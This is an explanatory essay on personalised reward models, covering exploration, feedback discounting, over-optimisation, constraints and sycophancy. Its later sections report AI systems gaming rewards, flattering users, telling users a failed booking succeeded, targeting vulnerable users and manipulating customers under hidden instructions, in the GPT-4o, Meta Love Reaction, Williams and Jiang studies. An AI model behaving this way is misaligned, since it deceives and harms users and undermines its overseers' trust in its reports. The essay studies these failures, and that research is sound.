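Exploration gives Ana some worse answers, so learning without it is appealing. Slivkins and colleagues note that this is sometimes possible when a system faces varied situations. A system that believes Ana likes short answers will still write a long one when she asks for a full tenancy agreement, and it can learn something about length from her reaction. If rewards are weighted sums of features, a greedy system, which doesn't explore, succeeds when her requests vary enough but may fail when they vary in only a few ways.

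Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves a similar result for variety among users. Rewards have the factorised form w_u · φ(x, y). After every comparison, the system refits the basis rewards φ and everyone's weights by maximum likelihood. It then draws answers with probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(η r(x, y, u))

where π₀ is the original policy, r is the estimated reward and η controls how strongly the system favours high scores. If users are diverse enough, total regret, measured on the answer that the system ranks first, stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs.

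The condition resembles the one in Park and colleagues' bound, but users' weights need to span only the directions in φ that could change which answer is best. The condition holds if the average of w wᵀ over users is invertible. With two basis rewards, users with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet this test. Users with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) don't, because their choices depend only on the sum of the two basis rewards and can't be used to separate them.

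The simulation had ten users, ten basis rewards and 400,000 rounds of feedback. Most of the regret came early in the run, and the total then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. But the simulation used about 40,000 comparisons per user, whereas Ana has made twenty.

The learner also explores more than the name "greedy" suggests. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and η is 1, every answer keeps at least 14% of its original probability, so the system never rules out a style. In the simulation, one answer in each comparison was chosen uniformly at random. Regret counts only the answer ranked first, so showing weaker answers alongside it doesn't increase regret. The theorem therefore shows that a system may need no exploration beyond this built-in randomness, but not that it is safe to always show the current favourite. It also assumes that tastes never change and that each user's best answer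 always leads by a fixed margin.

Kang proves that, without enough diversity, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. This minimum growth is much milder than lock-in, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm. It is also unclear when the bound applies, because its proof needs two reward models that give nearly identical scores but rank different answers first, and the assumption of a fixed margin seems to rule out such pairs.

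### Forgetting old feedback

If Ana's own preferences change, old comparisons mislead. A common remedy is to discount them by multiplying the weight of every past comparison by a factor γ each time a new one arrives. With γ = 0.9, the latest comparison has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The precision of a weighted average depends on its effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

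which approaches (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) as the history grows. For γ = 0.9, this is 1.9 / 0.1 = 19. The system never knows more about Ana than 19 equally weighted comparisons would tell it, even after she has made thousands.

| Discount factor | Comparisons until a weight halves | Effective sample, long history | Effective sample, Ana's twenty | Standard error of an estimated rate of 60%, long history |
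|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 15 | 11 points |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 18 | 8 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 20 | 3 points |

Discounting thus creates drift of its own. With a factor of 0.9, two estimates taken far apart typically differ by about 16 points even if her taste hasn't changed. A developer who mistakes such differences for changes in her taste may discount more heavily, which makes the estimate drift more.

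The best factor depends on how fast tastes change. If Ana's rate of choosing short answers follows a random walk, the standard formula for tracking it gives 0.9 only if the rate typically moves by about 5 points between comparisons. That would add up to about 23 points over twenty comparisons, and most people's tastes are unlikely to change that fast. A factor of 0.99 suits steps of about half a point, but it adapts slowly after a sudden change, since comparisons from before the change still hold half the weight 69 comparisons later.

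Discounting also helps reduce lock-in. As Ana's one dislike of style B fades, B's estimate climbs back from 1/3 towards 1/2. With γ = 0.9, A's estimate fluctuates enough to fall below 1/2 about a fifth of the time, so the system soon tries B again. Chaney and colleagues mention that popularity-based recommenders similarly discount old behaviour to stop their recommendations from stagnating. But discounting first removes the oldest comparisons, which Ana made before the system had enough data to steer what she saw. The remaining estimate is based almost entirely on pairs that the system selected. A steady supply of randomly chosen pairs would offset this.

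### When the system changes the person

Discounting treats Ana's latest choices as the best guide to what she wants. This is reasonable if she changed on her own, but less so if the system changed her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

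Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an assistant can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He rates them at −100 the first time, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he rates them at +100 from then on. If the assistant adds up his ratings as he gives them, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it is rewarded for converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have this kind of objective.

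A system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, much like fitting a reward model once and then freezing it. If Bob starts out as a sceptic, the system leaves him alone. If he starts out as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and tries to revive his interest if he ever loses it.

Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people, because the reward from changing their preferences comes too late to count. It doesn't remove the incentive to use clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and erodes trust later. Only a system that plans far enough ahead to include that later loss has an incentive to avoid it.

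Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One scores outcomes by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This lets the person's tastes change, but it rules out improvements that only the system could bring about, and nobody can observe what those preferences would have been. The most cautious objective allows an action plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the sceptic and the believer disagree, so the system must do nothing.

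More data would not settle which objective is right. Suppose the assistant urges Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and later loves. His ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may not be identifiable from the formal description of the problem, even if the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change.

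The same applies to Ana's comparisons. Her choices in June may be the better guide if the assistant's short answers have taught her to get to the point, but her choices in January may be better if those answers have worn down her patience for explanations she needs. A low discount factor favours the June choices and a frozen model favours the January ones, so a developer who sets these for statistical reasons is also choosing which of her preferences to serve. Asking her in June doesn't fully resolve this, because her answer would reflect the preferences she has by then.

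## Why does optimising a personal reward magnify its errors, and which constraints help?

Even if Ana's tastes never change, the system's estimate of them contains errors, and choosing answers by estimated reward magnifies those errors. An answer can get the top score because it is good or because its estimated reward is too high, so top-scoring answers tend to be overrated. Searching harder for high scores makes the overrating worse.

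### The winner's curse

Suppose the system writes 16 candidate answers to a prompt and shows Ana the one with the highest score. The candidates' true quality and the model's scoring errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winning score averages about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.5 above the mean.

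Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that gain is real. With score and quality both measured from their means,

expected true quality = score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so the true gain is half the promised one, or about 1.25. This is the same shrinkage that a prior applies to a person's average rating. But shrinking every score by half leaves the ranking unchanged. The system's promise becomes honest, and the same candidate still wins.

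| Candidates | Promised gain, error of 1 | True gain | Promised gain, error of 3 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

When the errors have a standard deviation of 3, nine tenths of the predicted gain comes from error. Under these assumptions, the true gain still rises with the number of candidates, but by less than predicted.

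### The same mistake on every prompt

In that calculation, each candidate's error is independent, so one winner might be a little too formal and the next a little too chatty. A personal reward model's errors are not independent, because they come from a few weights that apply to every answer.

Suppose Ana cares only about clarity, but the clearer answers in her comparisons were also the more formal ones. The model can't separate the two features and gives each a weight of 1. If clarity and formality vary independently among new candidates, the best of 16 for one prompt again has a predicted gain of 2.5 but a true gain of 1.25, all from clarity. The other 1.25 of the predicted gain comes from formality, and Ana gets about that much extra formality on average with every prompt. If she mildly dislikes formality, with a true weight of −0.5, her gain falls to 0.62. If the true weight is below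 −1, she would be better off with a candidate picked at random.

Fine-tuning makes this worse because a policy can learn to write formally across responses, whereas an error specific to one response gives it nothing general to learn. New feedback may not help much. If the system asks Ana to compare its two top-scoring candidates, both will usually be formal, so her choice will reveal little about formality. A shared reward model can also have wrong weights, but it has far more data to estimate them from, and its developer can test that one set of weights thoroughly, which no developer can do for a million users' separate weights.

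### How quality can fall outright

Best-of-16 sampling can only pick from what the policy would write anyway, but a longer search or training can push a feature well beyond any value it took in Ana's comparisons.

Suppose the assistant's usual answer is 500 words long, and cutting x hundred words changes Ana's true reward by x − x²/4. Her reward rises until 200 words are cut, then falls as the answer loses things she needs. She compared only answers close to 500 words long, where cutting a hundred words raises her reward by about 1. A reward model with a single weight on brevity fits those choices well and predicts that the gain continues at the same rate. It therefore gives its highest score, 5, to an empty answer, which changes her true reward by −1.25.

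Gao and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for such failures. A single score combines many things that people value, so quite different answers can score the same. Optimisation then favours the easiest way to score highly, and padding an answer is usually easier than reasoning better.

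### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation increases. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For best-of-N sampling the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gold reward followed

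R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and then declines. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

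More data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. Ana's twenty comparisons would be too few for this kind of training, which is why personal methods usually estimate only a few weights on features learned from other people.

How far can a policy safely move for a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the expected true gain cannot exceed

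σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the data limit the gain to 2.7σ for 20 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 15,000 times as much data doesn't even double the ceiling. They recommend letting K grow roughly as log(pM), since a larger budget risks exploiting errors. Taken literally, this gives Ana a budget of 3.0, equivalent to choosing the best of about 54 candidates. If only a tenth of responses are relevant to each prompt, the budget shrinks to 0.7, or the best of about four.

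These figures for Ana are only a rough guide. The theorem treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A model that learns feature weights can generalise to those other responses, correctly or not. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and the smallest dataset had 600 comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, though log M fitted almost as well. The trend also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

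Better reward models haven't removed the problem. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find meaningless strings that the top-ranked reward model on a public benchmark scored far above good answers from GPT-5.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who notices that a reward model overrates length can subtract a penalty for length. But the penalty doesn't weaken the optimisation, and exploiting other features that the model misjudges may now be the easiest way to get a high score.

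Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 2 and gives confident wording and accuracy a weight of 1 each. If the three features vary independently and equally, the best of 16 candidates will on average be 1.44 standard deviations above the mean in length and 0.72 above it in both confidence and accuracy. Setting the weight on length to zero raises the figures for confidence and accuracy to 1.25 each. Removing the length bias therefore strengthens selection for accuracy, but also for confident wording that is unrelated to accuracy.

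Penalising one feature can make the outcome worse when features are correlated. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a popular reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty made answers shorter, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One plausible reason is that caveats make answers longer, so the penalty discourages them.

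Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. To tell the difference, the tester has to optimise against the corrected reward and then measure several features of the resulting answers, including ones the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with such evidence.

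Training a policy directly on comparisons, as Kirk and colleagues did in PRISM-X, doesn't avoid these problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of policies trained this way follows the same curve as it does under reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

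A developer might remove the weight on brevity from Ana's reward model because it rewards blank pages. If the short answers in her feedback data also used plainer words, the system may then start writing to her as if she were a child.

### A penalty for leaving the shared policy

The standard constraint, which Stiennon and colleagues used in fine-tuning, is a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. For a personal system, the starting policy would be the one everyone shares. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 0.25. A strong penalty therefore keeps Ana's answers close to what everyone gets.

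The same β can allow very different amounts of optimisation for different people. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. When Ana picked the short answer ten times out of ten, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raised her weight from 1.63 to 5.25. With the same choices and the same β, this would weaken the penalty relative to the reward by a factor of about three. Setting a limit on the divergence instead of fixing β avoids this, and the limit can rise as she gives more feedback.

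The penalty also restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. A letter in a completely different tone may be exactly what Ana wants, but it departs much further from the shared policy than a wrong digit on her tax form does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and never gave a higher gold reward at the same distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping is still valuable for a personal model because nobody can observe when Ana's true reward starts to fall.

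### Scoring by a lower confidence bound

A model that knows how uncertain its estimates are can be more selective. Instead of ranking answers by their estimated reward, it ranks them by

estimate − κ × standard deviation

where κ sets the degree of caution. Because comparisons determine only differences between rewards, both quantities should describe the difference from a fixed alternative, such as the answer the shared policy would give.

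Suppose the model estimates Ana's weight on brevity at 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. She has seen few jokes, so it estimates her weight on humour at 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The two errors are independent. Compared with the default answer, answer A is one unit shorter, while answer B is half a unit shorter and contains a joke.

| Answer | Estimated gain over the default | Standard deviation | Lower bound, κ = 1 |
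|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, shorter | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B, a little shorter, with a joke | 1.3 | 1.01 | 0.29 |

B has the higher estimate, but A ranks first by the lower bound because B's estimate depends mostly on a very uncertain weight. For a new user whose weights are all uncertain, every lower bound may be negative, in which case the system gives the default answer.

In this example, the cautious choice of A gives up 0.3 of expected reward, and B is the better answer with a probability of 0.62. Using the lower bound also reduces exploration, because Ana sees fewer jokes and the system doesn't find out whether she likes them.

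Optimising a lower confidence bound on the reward also doesn't prevent empty answers. If brevity has an estimated weight of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a bound one standard deviation below the estimate rises by 0.7 for every unit of length cut, so the shortest possible answer still scores highest. The posterior describes uncertainty about the slope, but the model assumes that the slope is the same at every length.

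Researchers have more evidence for this kind of pessimism in shared models. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on plain maximum-likelihood rewards can fail where one trained on pessimistic rewards succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers well enough. They also cite work on ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer and disagreement between them counts against that answer. In one of those papers, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models trained on the same twenty choices can all make the same mistake.

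### Limits on the reward itself

A developer can also restrict which personal rewards are possible, for example by vetting a few reward functions and allowing only mixtures of them whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in LoRe. Suppose three vetted rewards score an answer with an invented source lower than an honest answer, by 2, 1 and 0.5. Every such mixture then scores it at least 0.5 lower, whatever Ana has chosen. If weights could be negative, as in PReF, a weight of −1 on the first reward and 0 on the others would score the answer with the invented source 2 higher than the honest one.

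This guarantee holds only where all the vetted rewards agree, and a mixture can't express a taste that none of them measures. LoRe also learns its basis rewards from data, so someone would still have to vet them. By Lamparth and colleagues' argument, vetting them means checking the answers a policy produces when it optimises them, as well as their accuracy on old comparisons.

Another way is to cap how far the personal score of an answer can differ from its shared score:

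r = shared score + (personal score − shared score, limited to the range −c to c)

Both scores need the same scale and the same baseline. With c = 0.5, Ana's feedback can move any answer's score up or down by at most 0.5, so an answer that the shared model scores more than 1 below another can never outscore it. The cap does stop answers from shrinking to nothing, because once the bonus for brevity reaches 0.5, further cuts add no reward, and the shared model will presumably give an empty answer a lower score.

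A cap on how far the system can move from everyone else's preferences disadvantages people with unusual tastes. No amount of feedback will get someone with a strong, genuine and harmless preference what they want. Efron and Morris's cap protects such people because it instead limits how far their estimates are shrunk towards the average. Keeping the system close to the shared model also retains that model's mistakes, including any high scores for gibberish.

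### Minimum standards

All the constraints so far allow some trade-off between personal appeal and other qualities. Suppose the system adds 5 to the score of every accurate answer. With a weight of 1.63 on brevity, an inaccurate answer has to be 3.1 units shorter to outscore an accurate one, but with a weight of 5.25, a difference of less than one unit can be enough. No fixed bonus is safe if personal weights can grow. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation can reduce both safety and reasoning ability.

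With a minimum standard, a high reward can't make up for a failed safety or accuracy check. The system first discards every candidate that fails a check, then ranks the rest by Ana's reward. If none passes, it refuses or gives a default answer.

The check must be much more reliable than it would need to be without personalisation. Suppose 4 of the 16 candidates contain an error, and Ana's reward model ranks them first because they are short, having left out the difficult part. If a checker independently catches 90% of errors, at least one of the four gets through 34% of the time, and Ana is shown an answer with an error. If the system picked at random from the answers that passed, she would see an error only 3% of the time. Optimisation selects for the checker's mistakes as well as the reward model's. A stricter checker misses fewer errors but discards more good answers.

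### Who decides what may be personal?

A developer can also avoid many of these problems by letting personal feedback affect only matters such as style, length and depth. Ana knows best how long she wants her answers to be, but her clicks are poor evidence about tax law. Her feedback can also correct errors about style far more easily than errors about facts, because she will notice an answer that is too formal but may never discover that a figure was wrong.

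OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer, within firm safety boundaries. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear.

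Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains which of the Spec's rules can be overridden and how. Only the Spec can set root-level rules, which users cannot override. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while context alone can be enough to override guidelines, the weakest defaults. An earlier version also separated root-level rules from defaults (OpenAI, 2025). If a personal reward model followed this scheme, a preference inferred from Ana's twenty choices could change only the guidelines, and she would have to ask explicitly to change user-level principles. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

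Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within Bounds*, proposed a three-tier framework in which governments set the outer limits, model providers add their own, and users personalise within both. The paper criticises technology companies for prescribing what counts as a good answer on subjective matters, but its framework still gives them the middle tier. The same objection applies to every constraint in this section that requires someone to vet rewards or set a standard, because the developer decides which preferences are legitimate.

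Limiting personalisation to style can still change substance, because the two overlap. The long answer about descaling a kettle contained a safety notice, so favouring the short answers Ana prefers also favours fewer warnings. People also disagree about what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and to be curious when it retired "style guidance", although neither is a matter of style.

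Distinguishing explicit requests from inferred preferences may work better. A nurse who tells the assistant to leave out basic warnings about medicines has made a decision that a nurse who merely clicks on short answers hasn't. The distinction protects people from the reward model's errors without requiring the developer to classify every preference, though it favours those who know what they can ask for. The developer still sets the root-level rules, but OpenAI's users can see them and argue against them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a public framework and calls for AI that more people can understand and help shape. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the new version.

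## Can a system win a person's approval without serving that person?

A personal reward model can predict Ana's reactions perfectly and still lead the assistant to give her bad answers, because people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them. Suppose Ana asks for a letter demanding her deposit back and says that the landlord had to return it within a week. The legal limit is a month. One draft confidently repeats her mistake, and another corrects it. If she would pick the confident draft 80% of the time, a reward model that predicts 80% is accurate, even though it favors the draft with the mistake.

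The remedies for estimation error don't help, because Ana's approval of a draft is a poor measure of whether the letter will get her money back. More choices would only reduce the model's uncertainty about the 80%. A prior learned from other people won't lower the estimate if they like agreement too, and a lower confidence bound rises towards the estimate as feedback accumulates. Researchers call agreement or flattery sycophancy when accuracy or the person's interest calls for something else.

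### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

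Slightly shifting only the weights on two feedback signals may be enough to make a system favor an agreeable answer over a correction. In a hypothetical case, suppose the primary signal scores the correction 1 higher than the agreeable answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 2 higher. With weights of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, the correction wins by 0.1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable answer wins by 0.2.

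OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

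OpenAI changed the system prompt, then restored the earlier model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to add an optional early testing phase. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities.

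### Meta's Love Reactions

Meta ran a more controlled version of the same experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict Love Reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they oversampled those replies to make up a tenth of their million training examples.

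They chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of replies with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that day, but people who already like it may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

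The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts. None of those versions had been trained directly on the predicted hearts. Han and colleagues then trained versions that were, adding the score to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them on at least a million live prompts per version.

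| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in live hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%, but the larger one is clear. People sent more hearts, as predicted, but the replies became less helpful by the standards of Meta's expert annotators. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. People often send a heart as a conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

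Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside independent checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the scores together.

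Hearts alone are far too rare to support a personal model. If Ana gets 200 answers a month and sends hearts at the average rate, she will send one every five months. A developer would have to infer what she approves of from other people's feedback, so her model might pick up their tendency to reward cheerful goodbyes.

### Targeting the people who reward it

A developer can see an average rise in cheerfulness, but may miss behaviour that appears only with a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on approval can produce such behaviour. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave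 them to encouragement to give in.

Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions gave other cues. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed.

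The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Even a random sample of 100 of the service's users would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting, filtering out the lies taught the model to talk users out of booking at all. Williams and colleagues built the vulnerable users' bad ratings into the simulation, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings but doesn't measure how common they are.

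Data from real users suggest that a system can win a person's approval without serving that person. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs (for example, by confirming that the government was following them), replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The most serious cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

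The training signal does not necessarily reflect this tendency in full. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 did not much change how common such behaviour was.

More recent models can also use a person's vulnerability without any training on that person's ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend, such as a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen models complied to some degree. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the hidden option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. Among nine open-weight models, the instruction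 increased the rate of such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was no issue.

This differs in cause from the 2024 experiment, because a business supplied the goal and ratings played no part, but it shows that the ability to tailor pressure to a weakness is already widespread. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

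### Why personal models raise the stakes

Suppose 98 of 100 people score honest advice 1 point higher than flattery, and the other two score flattery 3 points higher. A shared reward that averages their scores favours honesty by 0.92 points, so everyone gets honest advice. A system trained on a shared reward can treat those two people differently only if it finds cues in the conversation, as the model in the 2024 experiment did. A personal reward model has a variable for this difference, and if fitted perfectly, it would favour flattery by 3 points for each of them. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific models to worsen the effects they found.

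A learned prior could let a system win someone's approval without serving them as early as their first conversation. If lonely people in the data tend to reward flattery, a covariance learned from that data will raise a new user's predicted taste for flattery as soon as their other choices resemble those of lonely people. The same method can also protect someone like Ana, by learning that she reliably prefers correction when most people don't.

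### When does optimisation increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when training on human feedback makes a model agree more with false claims. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Every answer either endorses the claim or corrects it. With the usual penalty for leaving the original policy, the best policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(η r), where r is the answer's reward and η, the strength of optimisation, is the inverse of the penalty strength β. Let p be the share of endorsing answers under the original policy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(η r) over endorsing answers, and m₀ the average over correcting ones. Optimisation then changes the share of endorsing answers by

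p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

The numerator is the covariance between endorsement and exp(η r), so sycophancy increases exactly when that covariance is positive, that is, when m₁ exceeds m₀. Suppose the assistant endorses Ana's claim about her deposit 30% of the time, and every endorsement has a reward of 1 and every correction 0. With η = 1, the share of endorsements rises by 24 points to 54%. If the original policy almost never endorses the claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and a moderate reward for agreement has little effect.

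Under weak optimisation, the condition for agreement to increase reduces to endorsements scoring higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine endorsements in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Endorsements average only 0.3, and with η = 0.1 they become less common. With η = 1, m₁ is 2.91 and m₀ is 1.65, so endorsements become more common, which a developer who checks only the average scores would miss.

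The bias enters the reward through comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, endorsements score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them in these pairs is positive. Endorsements can therefore win most pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if people choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs but 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative.

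Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because the same misconception then affects both. If they are right, the bias is a particular problem for personal reward models, which learn from people judging answers to their own questions. A shared model can use independent labellers instead, but only Ana can supply her preferences.

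To see how often existing reward models favour agreement, the researchers took many factual questions in which the user suggested or insisted on a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it for each. The endorsements had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy, as the theory predicts. On the rest, the same optimisation reduced sycophancy.

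### Subtracting a reward for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that endorses a false claim, where

λ = max{0, (1/η) log(m₁ / m₀)}

In the first deposit example, m₁/m₀ is e, so λ is 1 and the share of endorsements returns to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest to the one optimisation would otherwise produce, among all policies that endorse the claim no more often than the original did. It leaves the relative probabilities unchanged among the endorsing answers and among the correcting answers, so a warm correction can keep its advantage over a cold one.

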